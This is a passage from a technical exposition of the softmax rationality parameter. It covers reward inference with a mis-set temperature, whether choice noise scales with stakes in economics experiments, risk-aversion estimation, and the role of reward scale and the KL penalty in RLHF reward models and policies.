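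He still finds the best plan, which is to take the better exit at both. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who needs only the best policy can tolerate many more errors. If the analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality, the agent only has to take every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. Maximum causal entropy agents don't always meet this condition, since they may prefer a slightly worse action that leads to more options. Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can lead the analyst to the wrong policy.

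Ignoring the scale of the reward can exaggerate the difference between weak preferences. An agent that picks A over B 50.5% of the time and one that picks it 49.5% of the time behave almost identically, but after normalisation their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly identical behaviour can correspond to distant normalised rewards under any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they suggest ruling out by setting a minimum size. An analyst can check whether the unnormalised differences are large compared with their standard errors.

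### Priors, bounds and known rewards

A wrong β does more than change the unit of reward when something else in the model has a fixed scale, the simplest case being a bound on the reward. In the earlier shop example, β was too low for the allowed range, so reward gaps of different sizes all came out as 1. Assuming too high a β makes the gaps smaller but keeps their ratios. Underestimating β is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it when the reward is bounded.

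A prior on the reward has a less abrupt effect. If β is assumed to be b, a normal prior with standard deviation s on a reward difference is equivalent to a normal prior with standard deviation bs on the log-odds. Changing b therefore changes how strongly the prior pulls the model toward even odds.

In the next table, the true β is 1, and two pairs of options have reward gaps of 1 and 3. The agent makes 20 choices from each pair, and the choice frequencies equal their expected values. The prior on each gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates are the most probable values.

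| Assumed β | Smaller gap | Larger gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.73 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.9 |

Without the prior, the ratio would be 3 in every row. The largest β gives the best ratio here because the prior is too narrow for a gap of 3, and a large β weakens the prior. With real data, the frequencies would also contain sampling error, and a stronger prior could reduce that error's effect.

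Estimating β together with the rewards doesn't avoid the problem. If the analyst penalises large rewards but not large values of β, the program can shrink every reward toward zero and increase β to compensate. The fit stays the same while the penalty falls toward zero, so the estimate of β grows without limit. A proper prior on β prevents this, but then the two priors determine where the estimate settles. If the log-odds across many pairs have a standard deviation of 3 and the prior on reward differences has a standard deviation of 1, the analyst will conclude that β is about 3, because the prior sets the unit in which reward is measured.

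Knowing part of the reward can be more helpful, because a wrong β can then produce inconsistent estimates. Suppose the true β for the good worth $3 is 1 per dollar, but an analyst assumes it is 2 per dollar. The log-odds of 3 at a price of zero then imply a value of $1.50, while the log-odds of 1 at a price of $2 imply $2.50. These values can't both be right, so the analyst knows something in the model needs to change.

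### Tests with a wrong β

In 2022, researchers usually gave β one default value for every type of feedback. That year, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek, Brown and Dragan reported simulations and a study with human participants in which fitting β to data for each type improved the learned rewards. They also found that overestimating β could make the learned rewards much worse.

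Bajgar and colleagues used small grid worlds to test how sensitive their variational method, QVIRL, is to a wrong β. They chose four β values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, generated demonstrations with each value, and analysed them under all four, which gave 16 combinations. They repeated the test with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They scored the results by comparing the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly optimal action.

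With little data, the method did best when the assumed β was lower than the true β. With more data, the pattern depended more on β, but a slight underestimate still generally did less harm than an overestimate. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ghosal and colleagues.

The preference for a low β probably depends on the amount of data and on the prior. Bajgar and colleagues' grid-world experiments use a normal prior with a fixed mean and spread for the reward in each state, so a wrong β also changes the strength of the prior. A low assumed β keeps the learner from inferring too much from a few actions, which is useful when there is only one demonstration. The test doesn't separate this benefit from other effects of β, and its score measures choice probabilities rather than errors in the reward. In the main experiments, QVIRL was given the same β that generated the demonstrations, so those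 results show how the method performs when β is known.

When demonstrators differ in skill, an analyst might set each one's β in advance from an estimate of how far that person falls short of the best policy. Kim and colleagues prove that this can fail even with good data. They fit one reward to all the demonstrators by maximum likelihood, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a preset β for each. They construct datasets on which some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, but every reward the method can return ranks the truly best policy below some other policy by at least a fixed amount. A method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators has the same weakness.

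Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their mistakes. Adjusting β doesn't solve this, because in a single choice between two options, a softmax agent with any positive β is more likely to take the better one. No positive β can therefore describe a person who usually takes the worse one.

Their alternative doesn't use β. For each demonstrator, the analyst states an upper limit on the expected reward that the person loses by not following the best policy. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. If the limits are correct, the true reward is always in this set, and adding a demonstrator can only shrink it.

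The limits are amounts of reward, however, so the analyst still needs a scale. Kim and colleagues use rewards that add up to one and point out that the limits must change in proportion under any other convention. If the rewards in a problem originally added up to 20, a loss of 0.5 becomes 0.025 after rescaling. Entering 0.5 anyway may exclude almost nothing, and using 0.025 with the original rewards may exclude the true reward.

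## Whether the temperature stays the same when the stakes change

A softmax agent with β = 1 chooses the best of three options worth 0, 1 and 2 with probability 0.665. If the rewards become 0, 4 and 8 while β stays at 1, that probability rises to 0.982. Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four, so a model with fixed β predicts that people choose far more consistently when more is at stake. If the temperature, 1/β, also rises fourfold, the choice probabilities stay the same.

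Whether the temperature stays the same matters whenever an analyst fits a model at one level of stakes and uses it at another. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car buyers' preferences under Denmark's very high tax on new cars and then predicted the effects of a lower one. Such a prediction requires an assumption about whether the shocks in buyers' choices stay the same size in kroner when prices fall.

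### Taste shocks and errors of judgement

If the noise consists of tastes that the analyst doesn't observe, whether the temperature stays the same depends on how the stakes change. A commuter who forgot her umbrella might pay $2 extra to avoid the walk to the bus stop. Quadrupling the fares doesn't change that $2, so β per dollar stays the same. But if the journey becomes four times as long, an unobserved nuisance such as a noisy carriage also lasts four times as long and matters more, so the unobserved part of the reward grows along with the observed part.

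If the noise comes from errors in judging value, there is some reason to expect it to grow with the payoffs. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2007) draws on experiments from the 1950s in which people identified tones. They confused the same tones more often when the full set covered a wider range. In much of the data from such experiments, the standard deviation of the error was roughly proportional to the range. If people judge money the same way, quadrupling every payoff quadruples the temperature and leaves their choice probabilities unchanged.

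The noise could depend on the range of the current choice or of the whole experiment. Researchers who studied tones usually used the whole experiment, while Wilcox uses the current choice. The difference affects how to test the prediction. If the noise depends on the range of the whole experiment, and every subject faces small and large stakes in random order, the noise is the same for both, so subjects are more consistent when the stakes are large. If one group faces only small stakes and another only large ones, the same theory predicts no difference between the groups.

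### A price for information

Choosing well takes effort, and an agent may decide how much effort a choice deserves. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, describe an agent that starts with some habitual choice probabilities P₀ and pays for moving away from them. It picks the probabilities P that maximise

Σ_i P(i) r_i − τ Σ_i P(i) ln[P(i)/P₀(i)].

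The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from P₀, and τ is the price of one unit of it. The solution is a softmax weighted by the habit:

P(i) = P₀(i) exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j P₀(j) exp(r_j/τ).

Ortega and Braun justify the logarithm with three requirements for a utility that explains an agent's behaviour. Utility must be a real number, more probable events must have higher utility, and the utility of two events together must be the sum of their utilities, apart from a constant. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so the function that turns them into utilities that add must be a logarithm. The argument leaves the multiplier τ free, so keeping τ the same when the stakes change is a separate assumption, though a natural one if the agent is giving up an hour of its time.

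A very high temperature returns this agent to its habit, whereas it makes a plain softmax agent choose evenly. The log-odds between two options are

ln[P(i)/P(j)] = ln[P₀(i)/P₀(j)] + β(r_i − r_j),

and larger stakes multiply only the last term. The next table applies the different accounts to rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The habitual agent starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its habit favours the worst option.

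| Account of the noise | Probability of the best option | After quadrupling the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 0.665 | 0.982 |
| Fixed price of leaving a habit | 0.343 | 0.946 |
| Proportional to the range of rewards | 0.665 | 0.665 |

An experimenter who knows the rewards can separate the habit from β by observing choices at two levels of stakes. The log-odds between the best and middle options are −0.10 at the original stakes and 2.90 at the higher ones. The reward difference and the log-odds both rise by 3, so β is 1. Subtracting β times the original reward difference, which is 1, from −0.10 leaves −1.10, the logarithm of the habitual odds of one to three.

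Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the starting probabilities differently in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Their agent doesn't know the rewards but can study the options before choosing. Studying lowers its payoff in proportion to the average reduction in its uncertainty, measured by entropy. The agent's best strategy follows the formula above, but P₀(i) is now the probability of choosing option i, averaged over everything the agent might learn. The agent optimizes these averages too, so they change with the stakes.

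Suppose an agent can keep what it has, worth 0, or accept an offer that is good (worth 1) with probability 0.4 and bad (worth −1) with probability 0.6. Each unit of information the agent acquires about the offer subtracts 1 from its payoff.

| Stakes multiplied by | Accepts a good offer | Accepts a bad offer | Accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.127 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.012 | 0.396 |

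At the lowest stakes, the agent refuses offers without investigating them. It starts to investigate only when the value of a good offer exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A softmax rule with a fixed β and no habit would instead accept a quarter-size good offer 56% of the time.

Quadrupling the stakes from 1 to 4 raises the log-odds of accepting a good offer from 0.07 to 3.58, a factor of about 49. An analyst who used plain softmax would infer a large increase in β, although the price of information is the same. Comparing good offers with bad ones avoids this mistake. The term for P₀ cancels, so the difference between their log-odds of acceptance quadruples with the stakes, from 2 to 8, as a fixed price predicts.

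### Games with larger payoffs

Games are a demanding test because each player's noise affects what the others should do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to the others. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey replaced the best response with a noisy one. In their quantal response equilibrium, each player is more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, given how often the other players choose theirs. The logit version uses softmax to calculate these choice probabilities.

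Take a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player earns 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The second player earns 1 whenever the first earns nothing. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up has an expected payoff of 9q and Down of 1 − q. For the second player, Left has an expected payoff of 1 − p and Right of p. The logit equilibrium therefore satisfies

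ln[p/(1−p)] = β(10q − 1) and ln[q/(1−q)] = β(1 − 2p).

In the Nash equilibrium, p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, which makes both players indifferent. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change this equilibrium, but it does change the logit equilibrium if β is fixed, here at 1.

| Payoffs | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| Four times as large | 0.742 | 0.126 |
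| Sixteen times as large | 0.568 | 0.102 |
| Nash equilibrium, any size | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Up is attractive when the second player sometimes chooses Left by mistake. As the payoffs grow, the second player makes that mistake less often, so the first player loses the reason to favour Up.

McKelvey and Palfrey found that the logit equilibrium fits data from matching pennies games much better than the Nash equilibrium. But estimating β separately for each experiment gives the model a good deal of freedom, so holding β fixed while changing the payoffs is a stricter test. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, ran this test on asymmetric matching pennies games, in which each player has two actions and the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. They found little support for the logit model's predictions about payoff size, though extending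 the model to let players differ improved the fit significantly.

Differences between players cannot remove the prediction, since quadrupling the payoffs still has the same effect as quadrupling everyone's β. But they can make the effect on the average much smaller. Suppose half of a group has a β of 0.1 and the other half a β of 10, and everyone chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1. On average, they take the better option 76% of the time. Quadrupling the stakes raises this only to 80%, because half the group already hardly ever errs and the other half still chooses almost at random. An analyst who fits a single β to the group's 76% would predict 99%.

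Diminishing utility of money has a similar effect. If utility is the square root of money, quadrupling the payments only doubles every difference in utility, so the log-odds in a single choice also double. The log-odds would double too if utility were linear and the temperature rose with the square root of the payments. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, quadrupling each chance quadruples the differences in utility, however much the person values the prize.

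Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018), in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, compared conventional payments with payments five times as large in eight games with three actions per player and four games with four actions per player. The subtitle, "Bigger is not Necessarily Better", summarizes their conclusion. Subjects played each game only once, so the study covers first decisions, not how quickly people learn to avoid costly errors.

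### Learned values that adapt to the range

When people learn rewards from experience, the range of rewards can affect both what they learn and how noisily they choose. Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri tested this in *Two sides of the same coin* (2021). Participants learned by trial and error which of two symbols won more often. One symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The researchers later mixed symbols from different pairs.

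| Symbol | Average points | Average as a share of the largest win in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Better one, large wins | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse one, large wins | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Better one, small wins | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse one, small wins | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A learner who remembers points should choose the symbol worth 2.5 over the one worth 0.75. But if the learner has divided each win by the largest one available at the time, they remember the symbols as worth 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, and so prefer the one worth fewer points. Learners in the study made systematic errors of this kind, and made more of them when the learning task was easier.

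Multiplying β by a different number in each pair can't reproduce these errors. If only the noise had adapted to the range, participants would have remembered that 2.5 points was the larger average and chosen it more than half the time. The rescaling therefore affected the remembered values. In the first phase, rescaled noise and rescaled values are hard to tell apart, because both make learners about as consistent with small wins as with large ones.

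Rewards can also be rescaled by divisive normalisation, in which a person judges each reward relative to the total or average of the rewards on offer. Adding an option with a middling reward then changes the rescaled value of the best one, which wouldn't happen under range normalisation because the smallest and largest rewards stay the same. In a 2023 study, Bavard and Palminteri varied both the number of options and the range, and their results contradicted divisive normalisation and favoured a range rule. In 2024, Hernán Anlló, Bavard, Palminteri and their colleagues reported that learned values depended on context in all 11 countries they studied, with 561 participants in total. They also offered participants described lotteries with matching payoffs and found that risk aversion did not explain the mistakes.

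A modeller who wants to use learning data to predict choices at new stakes therefore needs to know how people first encountered each option, because a fixed β and average payoffs are not enough.

### When greater risk aversion predicts riskier choices

The stakes can also change inside a model while the money stays the same. Economists often describe attitudes to risk by a utility function with one parameter, such as

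u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a,

where x is an amount of money and a larger a means greater aversion to risk. Consider a choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The agent applies softmax to expected utility with β = 1.

| Risk aversion a | Utility of $4 | Expected utility of the gamble | Probability of the sure $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 0.68 |
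| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

An agent without noise prefers the sure $4 whenever its risk aversion, a, exceeds about 0.08, and a more risk-averse agent should prefer it more strongly. In the model, however, increasing a makes the sure $4 a more likely choice only up to a = 0.38. Beyond that, it makes the gamble more likely. This happens because increasing a changes the shape of the utility function but also shrinks all the utilities, which can't exceed 1/a. With β fixed, smaller utilities push the choice probabilities toward 50/50.

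The reversal causes two problems for estimation. If an agent takes the sure $4 in 62% of choices, a could be about 0.17 or 1. At β = 1, no value of a gives a probability above 0.68 of taking the sure amount, so the model can't describe someone who takes it 80% of the time.

Wilcox showed that the usual models have this problem for certain pairs of gambles. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows it more generally, for the utility function above and another common one, x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω measures risk aversion. The result covers any two gambles of which less risk-averse agents prefer one and more risk-averse agents prefer the other. If each gamble's utility receives an independent shock from the same continuous distribution, normal or otherwise, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble eventually rises with risk aversion. That probability falls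 throughout only if the riskier gamble's expected utility minus the safer gamble's falls throughout. With both functions, the two expected utilities approach zero as risk aversion grows, so a negative difference must eventually rise back toward zero.

The turning point can be low. Apesteguia and Ballester compare a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. With the second utility function, an agent who chooses without noise prefers the gamble only if ω is below 0.19, but the model's probability of choosing the gamble starts to rise again once ω passes 0.75. Multiplying all the payoffs by a larger and larger constant lowers this turning point toward 0.19. In the limit, the model can't assign an ω above 0.19 to anyone who usually takes the sure amount.

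They also estimated ω from the choices of 253 Danish adults between gambles, using two models. The model with shocks to utility gave an estimate of 0.66, and the model with shocks to ω itself, which avoids the reversal, gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. Nobody knows the true values for these people, so the gap alone doesn't show which model is right, but theory predicts both its direction and its growth with risk aversion.

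Discounting can produce the same reversal. A very impatient agent values all distant payments at almost nothing, so a fixed β makes it nearly indifferent between them. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a yearly income of $15,000 rises once, either to $20,000 in year 5 or to $21,000 in year 10. The probability of choosing the later rise starts to increase once the annual discount rate exceeds 19%. The problem hardly matters in the Danish data, where the lowest turning point was a rate of 425% a year and the two methods gave almost the same estimates, 27% and 26%. The reversal need not occur when one of the payments is immediate, because discounting doesn't shrink that payment.

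### Repairs and their costs

Wilcox's repair, called contextual utility, divides the difference in expected utility by the range of utilities in the choice:

ln[P(safe)/P(risky)] = b × [U(safe) − U(risky)] / [u(best outcome) − u(worst outcome)].

Here U is expected utility and b is a precision with no units. In the example, the best outcome is $10 and the worst is nothing. Another fix applies the random shock to a instead of to the utilities. The agent then takes the sure $4 whenever a, after the shock, is above 0.082. One can also convert each gamble into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values equally, and apply softmax to those dollar amounts.

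The next table compares them using b = 5, a logistic distribution with scale 0.2 for the random a, and β = 1 per dollar for certainty equivalents.

| Risk aversion a | Shocks to utility | Contextual utility | Random a | Certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

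All three repairs work for this choice, and each has a price.

Under contextual utility, choices stay somewhat noisy however risk-averse the agent is. With b = 5, the probability of choosing the sure $4 never exceeds 0.924. Contextual utility also makes the noise depend on outcomes that hardly ever happen. A risk-neutral agent with b = 20 chooses the gamble over the sure $4 88% of the time, but adding a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000 to the gamble makes the range 100 times as wide and cuts this to about 50%. Between two different sure amounts, the ratio of the utility difference to the range is always 1, so the model would give the same choice probabilities for $5 against $4.99 as for $5 against nothing. Wilcox handles choices with a plainly better option separately.

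It also gives up a regularity that softmax guarantees. If a softmax agent chooses A over B and B over C, each more than half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Let A be a sure $5, B a 45% chance of $10 and C a 4% chance of $100. A risk-neutral agent with b = 20 chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 52% of the time, but A over C only 55% of the time, because the wide range of outcomes in C makes every comparison with C noisy. Wilcox counts this as an advantage, because experiments have found similar violations.

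Nor does the repair work for every pair of gambles. Wilcox proves that it does for gambles over the same three outcomes where the riskier one is a more spread-out version of the other with the same average. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with five outcomes:

| Outcome | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0 |
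| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

As ω rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the normalised advantage of the safer gamble falls from 0.093 to 0.076, so the riskier one becomes more likely to be chosen. Wilcox found support for the repair in a well-known dataset from one experiment, where contextual utility explained choices at least as well as the other models did and predicted them particularly well.

Making a random never reverses the effect of risk aversion on choices between gambles that risk aversion orders. But the agent then never takes an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, and real people sometimes do. Apesteguia and Ballester add a small probability that the agent reverses its intended choice, which they estimate at about 5% in the Danish data. With a random a, the model is no longer a softmax over rewards, because one shock moves the values of all the options together, and a log-odds of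 2 measures a distance in a rather than a difference in reward.

Certainty equivalents fail when both gambles have the same worst outcome. An extremely risk-averse agent values each gamble at little more than that outcome, so the difference in dollars shrinks toward zero as risk aversion grows. For example, suppose the safer gamble offers an 80% chance of $5, the riskier one offers a 50% chance of $10, and both otherwise pay nothing. At β = 1 per dollar, the probability of choosing the safer gamble falls from 0.75 to 0.52 as risk aversion a rises from 0.3 to 10.

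These models also differ in how stakes affect choice. With the utility function x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), multiplying every prize by four leaves choice probabilities unchanged under contextual utility or a random ω. With the utility function with parameter a, multiplying every prize by four has the same effect under contextual utility as multiplying a by four, so an agent with a = 0.1 and b = 5 takes the sure amount 83% of the time instead of 53%. The agent is more cautious at the higher stakes, although its precision is the same. A study that measures only how often people choose the safe option could confuse greater caution with a change in precision.

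### The units of the noise

Neil Stewart, Benjamin Scheibehenne and Thorsten Pachur argue in *Psychological parameters have units* that the problem comes from units. If utility is x^(1−ω) and x is in dollars, utility is in dollars raised to the power 1 − ω. β must be in the reciprocal of that unit, so its unit changes with ω. The β values of two people with different attitudes to risk therefore can't be compared directly, just as a length can't be compared with an area.

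Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates show how large this effect can be. With shocks to utility, β was 0.275 for the whole Danish sample and 128.8 for the most risk-averse fifth. The higher β offsets smaller differences in utility, so it does not mean that the cautious fifth chose hundreds of times more precisely. The difference in utility between 4,000 and 2,000 kroner is 10.3 at the whole sample's ω and 0.017 at the cautious fifth's, about 600 times smaller. Multiplying each difference by its group's β gives log-odds of 2.8 and 2.2. When Apesteguia and Ballester held β at the whole-sample value, the estimated ω for the cautious fifth dropped from 1.47 to 0.71.

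Wilcox found a similar pattern among 53 people who had each made 500 choices between gambles with prizes of up to £150. People with a higher estimated ω also had a higher estimated β, and ln β rose by about 4.24 for each unit of ω. The utility of one extra pound at a wealth of z is z^(−ω), so β times that utility is the same for everyone when z is exp(4.24), or about £69. This is near the middle of the experiment's prizes, so people's noise, measured in pounds, was roughly equal there.

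Building this relationship into the model would avoid the reversal for the gambles in that experiment, but Wilcox points out that the reversal would return for prizes of £100, £150 and £200. Matching everyone's utility at £69 leaves the most cautious people with an almost flat utility function above £100, so the model again predicts that they choose at random.

Even when the units are right, β and risk aversion can be hard to estimate together. In the choice between $4 and the gamble, a = 0.3 with β = 1 predicts the same choice frequency as a = 1 with β = 1.55. Offering a sure $2 against the same gamble distinguishes the two cases, because the agent takes the $2 with probability 0.48 in the first and 0.64 in the second. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2021) shows with simulations that the choices researchers often use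 don't allow precise estimates of a power utility function combined with a logit rule. *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne) warns that estimates become hard to interpret when a model's parameters are strongly correlated. Researchers can check for these problems before running an experiment by simulating choices from known parameters and testing whether the fitting program recovers them.

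### Comparing groups when the noise differs

Comparing groups raises the same difficulty even when utility is linear. In the earlier example of commuters in two cities, extra noise in one city could halve all its coefficients, and an analyst who tests each coefficient separately might mistake this for several differences in taste. Two groups may also have the same coefficient on time even though one cares more about time, because that group also chooses more noisily.

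Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to test for this in 1993. For two groups and a model with K coefficients, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to each group separately and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both groups together with the same K coefficients, but multiply all of them by an extra number θ in the second group. This number is the ratio of the second group's β to the first's.
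3. Double the difference between the log-likelihoods from steps 1 and 2. If the groups share the same tastes apart from scale, this statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. If the test doesn't reject shared tastes, fit the joint model again with θ = 1. Twice the resulting fall in the log-likelihood tests whether the noise is equal, with one degree of freedom.

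Suppose there are four coefficients and the separate fits have log-likelihoods of −500 and −600. If the joint fit with a free θ gives −1,101.5, the statistic for shared tastes is 3, below the 5% critical value of 7.8. If setting θ to 1 lowers the log-likelihood to −1,110, the statistic for equal noise is 17, above the critical value of 3.8. The analyst would conclude that a difference in noise explains the data well without a difference in tastes.

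The test of shared tastes should come first because, if the groups have different tastes, no single θ relates their coefficients, and the best-fitting value mixes taste with noise. Passing this test is weak evidence of shared tastes when the samples are small. With only one coefficient, the test has no degrees of freedom, because any difference could be due to noise. Interpreting even a clear result requires assuming that a difference that scales all the coefficients equally comes from noise.

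An experimenter can study stakes with the same procedure by treating low-stakes and high-stakes choices as the two groups. If rewards are measured in dollars and the high-stakes payoffs are four times as large, a θ of 1 means that β per dollar is the same in both groups, and a θ of 0.25 means that the noise has grown in proportion to the payoffs. Values in between suggest partial adaptation or diminishing utility of money. Randomly assigning people to low or high stakes helps because the two groups are then unlikely to differ in their tastes.

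## Reward scale in models trained on human preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to score answers, using the choices of annotators who read a prompt and pick the better of two answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Softmax is the model of the annotators' choices in the first stage and the form of the target policy in the second, and each use has its own temperature.

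### The Bradley–Terry reward model

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The Bradley–Terry model is softmax over two options with β = 1. A score gap of 1 means annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Azar, Rowland and colleagues note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the score can also serve as an Elo rating, the measure of strength in chess. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the usual chess scale.

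The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to maximise the sum of ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other) over all comparisons. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from Gemma2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. After one pass through about 33,000 comparisons, it scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs.

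Setting β to 1 is the convention described earlier, which puts scores in units of the annotators' temperature.

### What the comparisons leave open

Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x), which can differ between prompts, to the score of every answer to prompt x changes none of the predicted choices. If two answers to one prompt score 0 and 1, and two answers to another score 7 and 8, scores of 0 and 1 for both pairs would fit the data equally well. A developer therefore can't conclude from the higher scores that the model handles the second prompt better. The network assigns some constant to each prompt, but the comparisons can't be used to check it.

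The scale is also free if nobody knows how noisy the annotators are, for the reasons given in the section on fixing the scale.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what comparisons between sequences of actions leave undetermined, given unlimited data and, for the noisy comparisons, a known β.

| Comparisons | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between any possible parts of sequences | Rewards for impossible transitions |
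| Noisy, between complete sequences | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless, between any possible parts of sequences | At least a positive multiplier and rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless, between lotteries over complete sequences | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete sequences, plus a positive multiplier |

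The first row leaves no free constant because the parts can include a single step and an empty sequence, which has a return of zero. The log-odds of preferring the step to the empty sequence are β times the step's reward. This is useful in theory, but it is unclear how an annotator would compare a word with nothing.

Comparisons of complete answers are closest to the second row. Potential shaping can move reward from one word to another while keeping the difference between any two answers the same, so the comparisons don't show how the reward is divided among the words. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between sequences with different starting states, so the potential must be the same at every starting state. If each prompt is a starting state and annotators never compare answers to different prompts, each prompt can have its own potential, which gives the constant C(x).

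### The policy that the penalty produces

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen, so developers penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The objective has the same form as for the agent with a habit in the previous section, with the reference model in place of the habit. For one prompt, it is to choose answer probabilities π that maximise

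Σ_y π(y) r(y) − λ Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Here λ is the weight on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, not the lapse probability it denoted earlier. Azar and colleagues write this weight as τ, and other papers use β, γ or η.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

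λ ln Z − λ Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is a divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Scores | λ | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
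| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |

As in any softmax, adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the prompt constant C(x) doesn't affect the policy. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, since the policy depends only on r/λ. Readers can therefore infer little from a reported λ of 0.1 about how far a model may move from its reference unless the developer also reports the spread of the scores.

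For two answers, the formula becomes

ln[π*(y)/π*(y′)] − ln[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] = [r(y) − r(y′)]/λ,

which *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses in the same notation. Since r(y) − r(y′) is the annotators' log-odds, the policy multiplies the reference odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/λ. If annotators prefer one answer three to one, λ = 1 makes the model three times as likely to favour it as before, and λ = 0.1 makes it 59,049 times as likely.

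Fu and colleagues used λ = 0.005 in their main experiments. At that setting, a score gap of 1 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(200), so the best policy almost always gives the highest-scoring answer. A model trained for only one pass through the prompts is far from this optimum, so how far it moves depends on the length of training as well as on λ.

### Unanimous judgements

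If annotators prefer one answer 99% of the time, the score gap is ln 99, or 4.6. At 99.9% it is 6.9. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that beat a third with these probabilities. At λ = 1, the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's is ten times as high under the policy as under the reference model. Few people would notice the difference in quality between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it.

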